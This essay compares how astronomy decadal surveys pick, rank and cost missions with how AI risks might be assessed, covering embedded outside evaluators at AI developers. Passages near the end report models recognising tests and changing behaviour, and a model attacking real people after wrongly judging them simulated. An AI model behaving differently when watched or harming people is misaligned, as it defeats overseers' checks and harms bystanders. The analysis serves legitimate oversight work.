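The 2010 astronomy survey tried to keep the choice of scientific questions separate from the choice of hardware. Five science panels each chose four questions and one or two "discovery areas" for their part of astronomy, for a total of 20 questions and six discovery areas, all of equal priority. These panels then disbanded, and four other panels looked for telescopes and missions that could answer the questions. This arrangement was meant to prevent a problem Rieke had seen on two earlier surveys, where scientific goals were chosen because they suited a mission people already had in mind.

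The survey committee did not ask the science panels to rank the 20 questions, and the panels did not want to. Alan Dressler, who chaired one of the hardware panels, argued at the 2012 workshop that no group could have done it. The National Academies' 2015 review said that anyone can offer an opinion, but no one can know, whether astronomers should find out if habitable worlds orbit other stars before they find out how black holes grow.

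The comparison becomes easier when each question comes with a way to answer it, because a committee can then ask where the available money would buy the most progress. The 2010 committee badly wanted to detect planets around other stars directly, but no proposal for doing so appeared technically ready, while the Large Synoptic Survey Telescope was ready. The committee could act on that difference without deciding which subject mattered more. The 2015 reviewers concluded that no group could rank a whole discipline's priorities on science alone. Workshop participants from the other three fields agreed that separating science from missions would make their own process unworkable.

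This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The panels in the 2010 survey did not rank their questions, but nobody had asked them to. Dressler chaired the 2015 review, so it was hardly an independent test of the view he had expressed three years earlier. The science panels had also done some ranking already when they cut a much larger set of questions down to 20. It seems safer to say that experts can identify important questions without considering how to answer them, but struggle to rank those questions until they know what an answer would take.

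NASA's division directors complained that surveys which specify a mission in detail leave the agency little room to adapt when budgets or technology change. The reviewers suggest using a reference mission instead, a design that shows the science can be done at roughly a given cost. NASA may then build a different mission, as long as it achieves the same scientific goals.

### How Astro2020 chose a telescope that no team had designed

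The next astronomy survey, Astro2020, kept separate panels for science and for programs. The committee based its recommendations in the National Academies' *Pathways to Discovery in Astronomy and Astrophysics for the 2020s* (2023) on reports from both. It could also draw on earlier NASA-funded studies of four possible flagship telescopes, as SpaceNews reported. LUVOIR and HabEx would look for signs of life on planets around other stars, Lynx would observe X-rays, and Origins would observe far-infrared light.

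Teams that included many volunteers spent four years on the LUVOIR and HabEx space telescope proposals, according to Many Worlds' *NASA Should Build a Grand Observatory Designed to Search for Life* (2021). The LUVOIR team proposed a mirror either 15 or 8 meters across, and the HabEx team proposed a 4-meter mirror.

The committee recommended none of the four as designed. SpaceNews reported that it decided LUVOIR would cost too much, at about $17 billion, and might not fly until the 2050s, and that HabEx would fall short of the scientific goals. The committee asked instead for a telescope with a mirror of about 6 meters, at an estimated $11 billion, to launch in the 2040s. Scientific American's *Hunt for Alien Life Tops Next-Gen Wish List for U.S. Astronomy* says this telescope would study dozens of potentially habitable planets and other areas of astrophysics. Far-infrared and X-ray telescopes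 would follow it.

The LUVOIR and HabEx studies were useful even though the committee chose neither design. In effect, the committee used them to see how much more science a larger mirror would allow and how much more it would cost, then chose a design between the two. Knowing the costs, it also put the search for habitable planets ahead of X-ray and far-infrared astronomy in the order of construction, the kind of choice the 2010 science panels had avoided.

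However, no team had spent four years on a 6-meter telescope, so the committee knew less about its choice than about the designs it had passed over. It therefore recommended that NASA develop the technology before settling the design. According to Aerospace America, the agency would spend smaller sums making sure the technology worked before committing billions to one instrument.

A committee can compromise between proposed telescope mirrors by choosing a size in between, because a mirror can be almost any size. Some choices in AI policy also allow this, such as how many models a government tests, but many don't. For example, there is no obvious middle option between banning the release of a dangerous model and allowing it.

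### How readers misuse a list

The committee for the 2007 Earth science survey grouped its 17 missions into phases by when the agencies should carry them out, not by importance. People outside the committee soon began calling the phases "tiers," as if the first mattered most. Many also mistook the list of missions for the whole survey, but it covered only new measurements. The survey's main recommendation was a balanced program for studying the Earth as a single system.

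The National Academies drew from this the general lesson that many readers expect a single list and, if a survey doesn't provide one, use whatever comes closest, usually wrongly. Readers also tend to assume that a project the survey doesn't mention ranked low, so a committee should sometimes name the projects it considered and left out. Advocates have quoted panel reports to Congress and the agencies when they liked a panel's verdict better than the committee's. The reviewers suggested marking every page of a panel report "For Reference Only."

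If a committee declines to rank its recommendations, readers with a budget to spend will still infer a ranking from the headings, the order of the paragraphs or the relative length of the entries. The committee can reduce this risk by explaining what the order means or stating that it has no significance.

### Balance as a second criterion

Survey committees look for balance as well as merit, because going by merit alone could lead them to spend nearly everything on one project. The mission to Jupiter's moon Europa, as first designed, would have cost $4.7 billion, and the 2011 planetary committee could not have fitted it into any acceptable program. Committees spread the money among subfields and mission sizes, and between building spacecraft and analyzing the data they return. A subfield that goes too long without a mission loses its expertise, stops attracting good students, and cannot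 easily recover when its turn comes.

Besides judging each project on its own merits, a survey considers the balance of the whole list, so a modest project may deserve a place because nothing else on the list is like it. The 2013 solar and space physics committee put a package of low-cost research activities at the top of its new recommendations, followed by more frequent small missions. Foust's *Astrophysicists Gear Up for 2020 Decadal Survey* reports that Robert Kennicutt, who co-chaired Astro2020, thought astronomers had "too much of a fixation" on ranking giant projects and neglected theory, computing and laboratory work. The National Academies noted that Astro2020's charge included assessing the balance of investments in people and infrastructure.

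A committee that wants to keep a weak project can always say that the program needs it for balance. The National Academies warned that agencies find instructions about balance hard to follow or evaluate unless the committee defines the term. A committee could define balance by reserving a share for each subfield, which is easy to check but protects a subfield even when it has no good proposals. The 2011 planetary committee dropped the places that the previous survey had reserved for particular destinations.

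For AI, the argument for balance is stronger, because nobody knows which protection will fail. A funder who spent everything on making models refuse dangerous requests would have no other protection in place if someone got around the refusals. Spending some of the money on detecting misuse and limiting damage would be sensible even if each measure looked slightly worse by itself.

### What an AI assessment could rank

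An AI assessment could rank risks, research questions or protective measures. Risks are the obvious choice. Unlike questions in astronomy, they can in principle be compared in common units, such as deaths or money lost, so a committee could rank them by multiplying the likelihood of each harm by its severity. In practice the estimates are often too poor for this, as the UN panel found with deliberate pandemics. Even with a correct ranking of risks, a government would not know where to spend its money, because the worst risk may have no known remedy while a lesser risk has a cheap one.

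For research questions, the closest thing to a decadal survey is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which Casper and Mindermann (2026) describe as a complement to the International AI Safety Report. It grew out of a conference in Singapore in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff from AI developers and government safety institutes. The writers drew on the safety report and other lists of research priorities for a first draft, sent it to a 14-member steering committee and all the participants, and revised it over several rounds.

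The document covers four areas of research: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them in use, and making society more resilient when prevention fails. The writers added the last of these as a separate area in 2026, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. They call three priorities critical:

- research on preventing AI misuse and withstanding it, especially cyberattacks, sexual abuse material and biological and chemical weapons;
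- the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify;
- methods of testing and control that still work when a model can recognize a test or undermine oversight.

The writers do not rank these three. A note for policymakers lists about 35 research directions under seven headings, again without ranking them or giving their costs. The writers thus did much the same as the science panels of 2010, which only selected the important questions. A funder who could afford five of the 35 directions would have to choose them without the writers' help. The note begins with cyber misuse and ends with loss of control, and a hurried reader could easily mistake that order for a ranking.

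The document was meant to identify points of wide agreement, and it emphasizes research on which competitors can cooperate without giving up much. This probably helped bring in both American and Chinese developers. But agreement is a different criterion from value for money, because valuable research that would embarrass or burden a developer is less likely to win everyone's support.

Protective measures are the best candidates for ranking because they resemble the missions in a survey. A measure has a cost, needs someone to carry it out, and may or may not be ready. One measure can also reduce several risks, much as one telescope can answer several questions. For example, Casper and Mindermann recommend incident reporting for both cyberattacks and harm to users' mental health.

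They also give a reason not to rank research alone. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that on child sexual abuse material the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards. A ranking of only research questions would leave out the option of making companies use what already exists. A list of protective measures can still include research, which would then be compared with measures that would work now.

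### Whether to rank or describe

The International AI Safety Report presents evidence and makes no policy recommendations, and there is a good case for this. Governments can agree on what a model can do while disagreeing about whether to worry more about a rare catastrophe or frequent smaller harms. Ranking requires settling that disagreement, and the losing side may then reject the evidence along with the ranking. A list that directs money also attracts lobbying, and developers would have reason to push for measures that cost them little or cost their rivals more. A numbered list can also make weak estimates look precise.

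One argument for having experts rank measures is that officials must choose among them with or without advice. If experts only summarize the evidence, people who know less about it make the choice, and lobbyists can influence them out of public view. A ranking also helps officials who want to act. Colleen Hartman of NASA told the 2012 workshop that surveys are both "swords and shields." A program manager can use a high ranking to argue for a new project and later to defend it. An official who wants to start a program of independent model testing, against a ministry's other demands, has no such document to cite.

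The two tasks can go to different bodies. International authors can describe the evidence for everyone, while a committee ranks measures for one government, or for several that share a fund. The committee would state its values and budget, and another government could use the same evidence to reach a different ranking. If a ranking turned out badly, its critics would have less reason to distrust the evidence report, because a different body wrote it.

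### When uncertainty changes the order

A small example shows how far a ranking of protective measures can go. All its numbers are invented. Suppose a government has $70 million to spend and sets the expected yearly harm from AI at 100 points. Its advisers estimate how many points each of three measures would remove:

| Measure (invented figures) | Cost | Points removed, best estimate | Points removed, range | Points per $10 million, best estimate | Points per $10 million, range |
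|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | $20 million | 5 | 4 to 6 | 2.5 | 2.0 to 3.0 |
| Screening of DNA orders | $50 million | 6 | 5 to 7 | 1.2 | 1.0 to 1.4 |
| Independent testing of models | $50 million | 8 | 1 to 20 | 1.6 | 0.2 to 4.0 |

By the best estimates of value for money, reporting ranks first, testing second and screening third. Reporting stays ahead of screening even at the bottom of its range, where it removes 2.0 points per $10 million, because screening removes at most 1.4. Testing could rank first if it works as well as its supporters hope, or last if it works badly.

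The government can afford reporting plus either screening or testing. It should fund reporting now, because both packages include it. Screening and testing cost the same, so testing is the better choice only if it removes more points than screening, which removes about 6. The best estimate for testing is 8, so a government that had to decide today would choose it. If testing removed only 3 points, the government would remove about 3 fewer points a year than if it had chosen screening.

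A pilot study may be better than deciding today. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that testing removes either 2 points or 14, with equal probability, which averages 8. A study that revealed the answer would let the government choose testing in the good case and screening in the bad one. The average would then be

½ × 14 + ½ × 6 = 10 points.

The study adds 2 points a year, a third of what screening adds for $50 million. At that rate, it would be worth about $17 million, minus the harm done while waiting for the result. The Astro2020 committee reasoned similarly when it asked NASA to pay for technology before settling on a design.

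The calculation assumes the measures' effects add up, but testing might catch failures that reporting would have revealed anyway. In that case, the two together would remove fewer than 13 points. Screening works on a different risk, so it overlaps less with reporting, and a committee concerned with balance might choose it for that reason. The calculation also gives one great disaster the same points as many small harms if the expected damage is equal, which some governments would not accept.

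A committee could justifiably use these figures to rank reporting above screening and leave testing unplaced. It would also state the 6-point threshold at which testing overtakes screening. It should add that "unplaced" does not mean last, because some readers will assume it does.

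## Independent checks on what advocates claim

A survey committee depends on others for cost estimates, and the people who know a project best are usually the ones who want it built. In 2001 the astronomy survey committee estimated that the telescope later named James Webb would cost about $1 billion. NASA launched it in December 2021, and it cost roughly $10 billion, including its first years of operation. Inflation explains only a small part of the difference.

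### Why Congress required outside estimates

Webb's overrun was unusually large, but the National Academies had already concluded in 2006 that major missions were costing well over what the surveys had assumed. NASA then struggled to balance large, medium and small missions, so a mistake about one telescope's cost could hurt unrelated projects.

This could happen without anyone being dishonest. Engineers underestimated how hard the work would be, and budget cuts prolonged construction, which raised its cost further. Teams also had what the Academies call "an insidious disincentive" to set money aside for surprises, because a team that does so looks more expensive than a rival that doesn't, and may lose to it.

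The Academies tried a remedy in 2007, when NASA and the Department of Energy asked them which of five missions in the Beyond Einstein program should fly first. The reviewing committee compared the missions' expected costs with independent estimates of the probable cost, and examined how much slack each plan had in its schedule and technical performance. In the NASA Authorization Act of 2008, Congress required the Academies to include independent estimates of missions' lifetime costs and technical readiness "wherever possible."

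For this work the Academies hired the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that runs a federally funded research center for military space programs. The 2010 astronomy survey was the first to use Aerospace's cost and technical evaluation, or CATE. The leaders of the 2011 planetary survey considered other contractors but also chose Aerospace, partly because it had done the job before.

### How Aerospace turns a design into a cost

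Aerospace needs a fixed design that is detailed enough to price. Its analysts estimate the cost by comparing the design with a database of past missions. They add reserves based on how much costs grew on earlier projects and how mature the design is. Then they look for technical risks and estimate how much these could add to the cost. For example, a spacecraft may become heavier as engineers learn more about it, or a late instrument may delay the launch while the whole team stays on the payroll. The survey committee receives a total cost estimate and a rating of technical risk.

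Suppose a team estimates that its orbiter will cost $1 billion, but past missions suggest that the same design should cost $1.2 billion. Aerospace then adds $300 million in reserves, $150 million for likely growth in the design and $150 million for likely delay, which brings the total to $1.8 billion. Only $200 million of the $800 million gap comes from disagreement about the cost of the proposed design. The other $600 million covers costs outside that design, which the team has the least reason to mention.

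This makes a CATE more pessimistic than many other independent estimates. It can also affect the science ranking, since a mission that is good value at $500 million may be poor value at $1 billion. The committee adds up the costs of its chosen missions year by year and checks the total against the budget it expects.

Aerospace exchanges information with the advocates. In the 2011 survey, the science champions who sat on the design teams also relayed questions among the teams, the panels and Aerospace's analysts. The panels criticized the estimates and sent back corrections. Advocates could therefore correct factual mistakes, but they didn't set the final estimate.

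The method has gaps. Surveys have exempted projects below a cost threshold that has varied from about $350 million to $750 million. For the 2010 survey, Aerospace assessed eight space missions in full but gave only qualitative judgments on nine ground-based projects, because it had too little data on earlier ground-based projects. When the United States was supplying one instrument for another country's spacecraft, the analysts might see little of the rest of the mission, and if the American share was small, the project could escape the check however risky it was as a whole.

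### A Europa mission that cost too much

The 2011 planetary committee wanted to send an orbiter to Jupiter's moon Europa, which probably has an ocean under its ice. Aerospace estimated that the Jupiter Europa Orbiter would cost $4.7 billion, which the committee could not fit into any acceptable program. The committee still ranked the mission second among the large ones, behind a rover that would collect rock samples on Mars. But it told NASA to fly the orbiter only if engineers made it smaller and the planetary budget grew. Aerospace had estimated the rover's cost at $3.5 billion, and that had to come down to $2.5 billion.

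NASA dropped the orbiter and designed a spacecraft that circles Jupiter and flies past Europa dozens of times, which limits its exposure to the planet's radiation. That spacecraft, Europa Clipper, launched in October 2024, and the mission costs about $5 billion. Some of this is inflation, but the new design saved much less than its supporters had hoped. Aerospace's check had stopped the committee from building a program around an unaffordable mission, but it didn't include an estimate for the replacement because Aerospace had priced only the orbiter.

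### False precision and the two-step remedy

A CATE prices one version of a mission, which the National Academies call a single point design. NASA may build something quite different, so an estimate with two significant digits can suggest far more certainty than anyone has. The Academies' reviewers thought such an estimate was most useful for checking that a recommendation was reasonable. They also wanted each survey to explain what its figures are for. A congressional aide could easily mistake a rough indication of a project's scale for a cap on what NASA may spend.

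Wanting a more accurate cost estimate can also make the mission worse. Analysts can price a detailed design more accurately than a sketch, so teams settle details too early and stop looking for cheaper or cleverer ways to do the science.

The need for cost estimates can even end up determining how the survey is run. Aerospace's first results are due around the middle of the process so that the committee has time to react, which means the committee has to pick its candidates early. An idea that is not ready to price by then is at a disadvantage whatever its scientific merit. The solar and space physicists, who had few existing designs to draw on, gave their ideas a five-week preliminary study before choosing which to send to Aerospace. After seeing the results, they also asked for estimates of three cheaper variants.

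The reviewers, one of whom worked for Aerospace, proposed keeping the method but using it in two steps. Early in the survey, analysts would give most or all concepts a rough estimate, accurate to a factor of two or three. They would later fully evaluate only the concepts that the committee still wanted after a first round of ranking. A rough estimate of $1 billion might mean a cost anywhere from about $350 million to $3 billion. That range is too wide for planning a budget but narrow enough to separate a small mission from a flagship, and a team can get a rough estimate without freezing its design.

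### What METR may see and publish at Anthropic

An AI developer that judges its own model safe is much like a team estimating the cost of its own telescope. In the autumn of 2026, two leading developers began letting outsiders check their claims from inside the companies.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The team has six people, according to Dmytro Sizov's 2026 report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can make METR remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally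 privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

METR published its first results under this arrangement three weeks later. They concerned a claim in Anthropic's August risk report that AI was making the company's research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report put the central estimate just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

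METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An independent check is useful because it lets an outsider test a developer's conclusions, as METR did here with Anthropic's own data, and lets the public learn which ones were confirmed and which were questioned.

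The public learned little about why. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said the information could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the hidden material was open to more than one interpretation. This makes the redactions more troubling, because other experts might have read the same evidence differently.

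A committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions in November. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to supply the full report or the redacted material, though the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

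Anthropic's commercial worry is real, and here it is also a safety worry, because a recipe for faster AI research would help every competitor. But keeping information from competitors doesn't require keeping it from everyone. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) suggests that developers file a full version with a regulator and that someone other than the developer settle disputes over redactions. Khan was writing about the transparency reports in a framework OpenAI had proposed, but the same arrangement would suit METR's work.

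### Narrower terms at OpenAI

In November, OpenAI signed up the outside groups METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for secure work on site, conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and a way to resolve disputes. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

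Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people from Apollo are working at OpenAI. They are investigating whether models try to subvert the methods meant to align or control them, or to control their successors. They will look at training, evaluations and how OpenAI uses the models internally. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work.

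Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. This may be the closest parallel to a CATE, because the outsiders start from the developer's work and check how it reached its result.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the program falls short of Altman's pledge, but considers the four groups credible and their projects worthwhile. Evaluators can still answer a narrow question well, but OpenAI helped choose the questions for these projects.

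### Who picks the assessor, and who pays

Aerospace works for the Academies, so a mission team that dislikes an estimate cannot fire Aerospace. METR, by contrast, is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people and too many personal ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees.

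Gyges wrote this in September, before METR had published anything under the new agreement. METR's November reports count against the idea that it can't or won't contradict its host, but the point about authority still stands. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't ask its examiners to leave. Other checks are just as voluntary. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had always submitted its models to the institute until it released Claude Mythos 5.1 without doing so.

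Money raises a similar difficulty. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access and free use of their models. Taking no payment protects METR from one kind of pressure but makes it hard to expand. Anthropic has also brought in the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture is large enough to hire the people METR lacks, but it has a business relationship with the developer it is checking. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to fund them.

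### A research center as the assessor

One proposal would give the work to a federally funded research and development center like Aerospace. Such a center is a private organization, usually run by a university or a nonprofit, that works mainly for a government sponsor. Its agreement with the sponsor limits the outside work it can take, so it can't come to depend on the companies it assesses.

In a memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, a policy fellow applies this to an executive order of June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency helps set classified benchmarks for the cyber abilities of AI models and then decides which models meet them. The order asks developers to give the government access to any model that does for up to 30 days before its first release to selected partners. The fellow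 objects that nobody outside the agencies involved can catch a mistake, which might put a harmless model through a costly delay or let a dangerous one be released without safeguards.

Under the proposal, a developer would volunteer its model and the Defense Department would assign it to a center. The center would test the model in a secure, isolated environment and keep full logs. For each benchmark, it would report that the model exceeds the threshold, that it does not, or that the result is undetermined. The agency's director would still make the decision. The memo names four possible centers, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. It suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million for each year after that.

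| Check | Who picks the assessor | Who decides what to do with the result | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace, for a decadal survey | The Academies | The survey committee | The cost estimates, in the survey |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's report, with redactions |
| Four groups at OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Their reports, with possible redactions and delays |
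| Proposed research centers | The Defense Department | The director of the National Security Agency | Little, because the reports are classified |

The proposal solves the problem of commercial dependence, and its "undetermined" category sensibly guards against false precision. But it gives neither an international panel nor the public anything to read. The centers would also depend on a defense sponsor that has its own uses for powerful models, and they would test only what the classified benchmarks cover. Developers could also decline to take part.

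Khan also suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, the government might do the assessments itself faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors could. It would first need skilled testers and access to the models.

### A spacecraft doesn't know that it is on the scales

Even a fully independent AI risk assessor with complete access would have a harder job than Aerospace. Mission costs are measured in dollars, and an estimate can be checked against the actual cost once the mission is over. Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's ability to speed up its own development. A forecast of an unlikely catastrophe may never be clearly tested.

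The engineering methods are also hard to apply to AI. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them. That method needs a list of possible failures, which nobody can draw up for general-purpose AI. Jackson and colleagues add that an AI system's output can hide its errors.

Testing AI also presents a difficulty with no counterpart in spaceflight, because a model may recognize a test and behave differently as a result. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that pre-release tests suggest several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the institute's tests of an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model nearly always considered that it might be in an evaluation.

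A model can suspect a test without acting on the suspicion, and Anthropic's own audit tried to separate the two by examining the model's internal activity. In 43% of the audit transcripts, it found signs that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong author cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Analysts who know that teams underestimate costs by a third can correct for it, but nobody outside Anthropic knows in which direction to correct the audit's results.

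A model may behave well only when it thinks someone is checking, but it can also behave badly because it thinks it is being tested. During a test by the institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who were not involved in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behavior as important evidence even when the model seems to believe that nothing is real.

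When a model detects that it is being tested, good behavior is weak evidence of safety, but bad behavior is still a warning. An assessment should not average the two as if they were the same kind of evidence.

Access during development helps with some of this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late, because a model can do serious harm inside the company before release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. An assessor embedded in the company can examine those procedures and the records of ordinary work, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. But a model that suspects tests everywhere may act as if it is being tested during ordinary work too.

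### What an AI assessment can use

The costing method would work well for protective measures, because a program of incident reporting or model testing has staff, equipment and a schedule that analysts can compare with those of similar government programs. An assessment that ranks such measures should get an independent estimate of their costs, including reserves for delay. Their benefits are much harder to estimate, and the assessment shouldn't let a precise cost figure make a rough estimate of the benefits look precise too.

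To check claims about the risks themselves, an assessment could start building a record like the one Aerospace already has. Developers publish predictions and safety claims with each new model. A standing body could log these, then add what outside testers found and which incidents followed. After several years, it would know whether a company's assurances tend to be too optimistic, and on what subjects. The record would be imperfect, because companies change their methods and the absence of a disaster so far proves little, but assessors now have hardly anything like it.

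The two-step check would transfer to AI if the first step were changed to err toward sending too many models on to the second. An assessor could quickly screen every frontier model into a broad band of risk, then study the worrying ones in depth. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework that already produces such bands and records the assumptions behind them. The change is needed because nobody would further examine a dangerous model that a rough screening made look safe, whereas a rough cost estimate that makes a good mission look too expensive loses the field a mission. An "undetermined" result should therefore also count as a reason to study a model in depth.

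The condition most clearly missing for AI is the assessor's independence from the developer. The surveys had independent checks because Congress required them and the Academies chose who would do them. For AI, a government could require developers to give assessors access as a condition of releasing a frontier model, and let the assessment body appoint the assessors. Developers could pay through a common levy, so that no company would be paying its own assessor. An international panel can't impose any of this, but it can decide how much weight to give developers' unchecked claims, and note beside each one that no independent assessor has checked it.

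## How disagreement is handled and recorded

Experts can disagree about what the same evidence means, even after outsiders have checked it. A decadal survey committee usually settles its disagreements in private and publishes one set of recommendations. This suits a field asking Congress for money, but it is riskier for a hazard assessment, because a government may need to know that some authors thought the danger much greater than others did.

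### What consensus means on an Academies committee

EPA's *NRC Report Development Procedures* (2016) reprints brochures, one of them revised in 2005, in which the Academies explained their rules to committee members and reviewers. Members should strive for consensus, but not if it would substantially weaken their conclusions. Most committees end up unanimous. In practice, consensus means that every member has signed off on the text, even if some disagree with parts of it. A member may sign because they think the report is mostly right, or because colleagues changed one sentence in return for keeping another.

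Readers can't see the compromises a survey committee makes, because its members deliberate in private and the Academies generally don't credit the people who drafted each chapter. The outside reviewers' comments are confidential too. The committee must respond to them in writing but need not agree, and a monitor decides whether the responses are adequate.

A member who can't accept the majority's view has the right to publish a dissent of up to 5,000 words. It goes in an appendix, and the introduction and table of contents must mention it. The dissenter must keep to the statement of task and describe the majority's position accurately. The chair of the Academies' Report Review Committee handles any questions about whether material in the dissent is appropriate. The National Academies' *Principles and practices that guide our work* describes the same system of anonymous reviewers and monitors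 but does not mention dissents.

The Academies call dissents rare, as did the journalist Jeffrey Mervis in *Animal Testing Dispute Splits NAS Panel*, his report on a 15-member laboratory animal panel that seemed likely to produce one after nine quarrelsome meetings. Nobody seems to have published a count. The nearest figure is for the expert panels that the National Institutes of Health convened on disputed medical questions from 1977 to 2013, which allowed minority reports. According to *Minority Reports*, by the philosopher Haixin Dang (2023), these panels produced more than 160 consensus reports and only three minority reports, a rate of under 2%.

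A low rate of dissent could mean that committees usually agree, or that members find dissenting too burdensome or risky. A dissenter takes on extra unpaid writing and opposes colleagues who may later review their grant applications. Someone willing to do this may object to much more than a single finding. In the National Academies' *Minority Statement* (1992), attached to a study of research integrity, the dissenters declined to support the report at all. They complained, among other things, that it treated scientists unfairly and defined misconduct ambiguously.

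### Two committees that published their disagreements

Some smaller Academies studies in space science have recorded disagreement in more detail than surveys usually do. In 2000, a task group advised NASA on how to avoid carrying microbes to Jupiter's moon Europa. Its members agreed that NASA had a duty to protect Europa, and that the evidence for an ocean there was persuasive but not definitive. They disagreed about how strict the rules should be.

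In the National Academies' *Recommended Planetary Protection Strategy for Europa*, the majority wanted to keep each mission's chance of ever contaminating Europa's ocean with a living organism below 1 in 10,000. To check this, NASA would estimate how many microbes the spacecraft carried, then multiply by the chances that a microbe would survive the trip, reach the ocean and grow there.

Some members thought a new standard was unnecessary because NASA could extend its existing rules for Mars to cover Europa. Others disputed the last step of the calculation, the chance of growth. They argued that it was "indistinguishable from zero" because no known organism could survive the cold, dryness and radiation of the journey and then multiply in a salty ocean under extreme pressure. The majority put the chance at one in a million, citing how little anyone knew about Europa's ocean or the limits of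 life.

A reader can therefore trace the dispute to particular assumptions and see its practical effect. Both minorities would have let NASA send an orbiter that had been cleaned to the standard of the 1970s Viking missions to Mars but not sterilized. The majority also admitted how much its method relied on judgment. It had taken the 1 in 10,000 limit from older international resolutions, and its sample calculation left out the uncertainty in each factor. A later National Academies study criticized this kind of calculation because many of the factors are not independent and nobody can estimate the number of microbes precisely.

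The executive summary, which many officials would read instead of the full report, is the weakest part of the record. The National Academies explained the majority's reasoning in the summary's main text and the minorities' arguments in a footnote.

A 1995 task group disagreed about whether NASA should finish Gravity Probe B, a satellite designed to measure how the spinning Earth drags space around it, as Einstein's theory of gravity predicts. NASA had spent about $240 million on the project and needed another $340 million. In the National Academies' *Review of Gravity Probe B*, the majority favored finishing the satellite because it would directly test a basic law of nature and had a remote chance of producing a revolutionary result. A significant minority thought its purpose was too narrow, since nearly every expert already expected Einstein to be right. Several members also doubted that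 ground tests could show how the instrument would behave in space, and thought some unknown disturbance was likely to spoil the measurement.

NASA launched the satellite in 2004. Unexpected electrical forces disturbed its gyroscopes, and after years of extra analysis the team measured the dragging effect with an uncertainty of about 19%, against a goal of 1%. The result agreed with Einstein's prediction. The doubters were right to expect trouble, although they hadn't identified its cause. Outsiders could learn from their reasoning because the task group published it as well as the majority's view that the mission had a "reasonably high probability" of meeting its goals.

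Both groups described their disagreements in the text without naming anyone, so members could record their doubts without publicly disagreeing with their colleagues.

### Panel reports and rejected projects

In a decadal survey, disagreement is easiest to see where a panel's report differs from the committee's, as it did over the Large Synoptic Survey Telescope in 2010. The panel gives its advice before the committee decides, so its report isn't a dissent and can't address the committee's reasons.

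Advocates still quote panel reports to reopen decisions they dislike, even though these reports have no official standing. The Academies' 2015 reviewers warned that this causes confusion, "if not deliberate misdirection."

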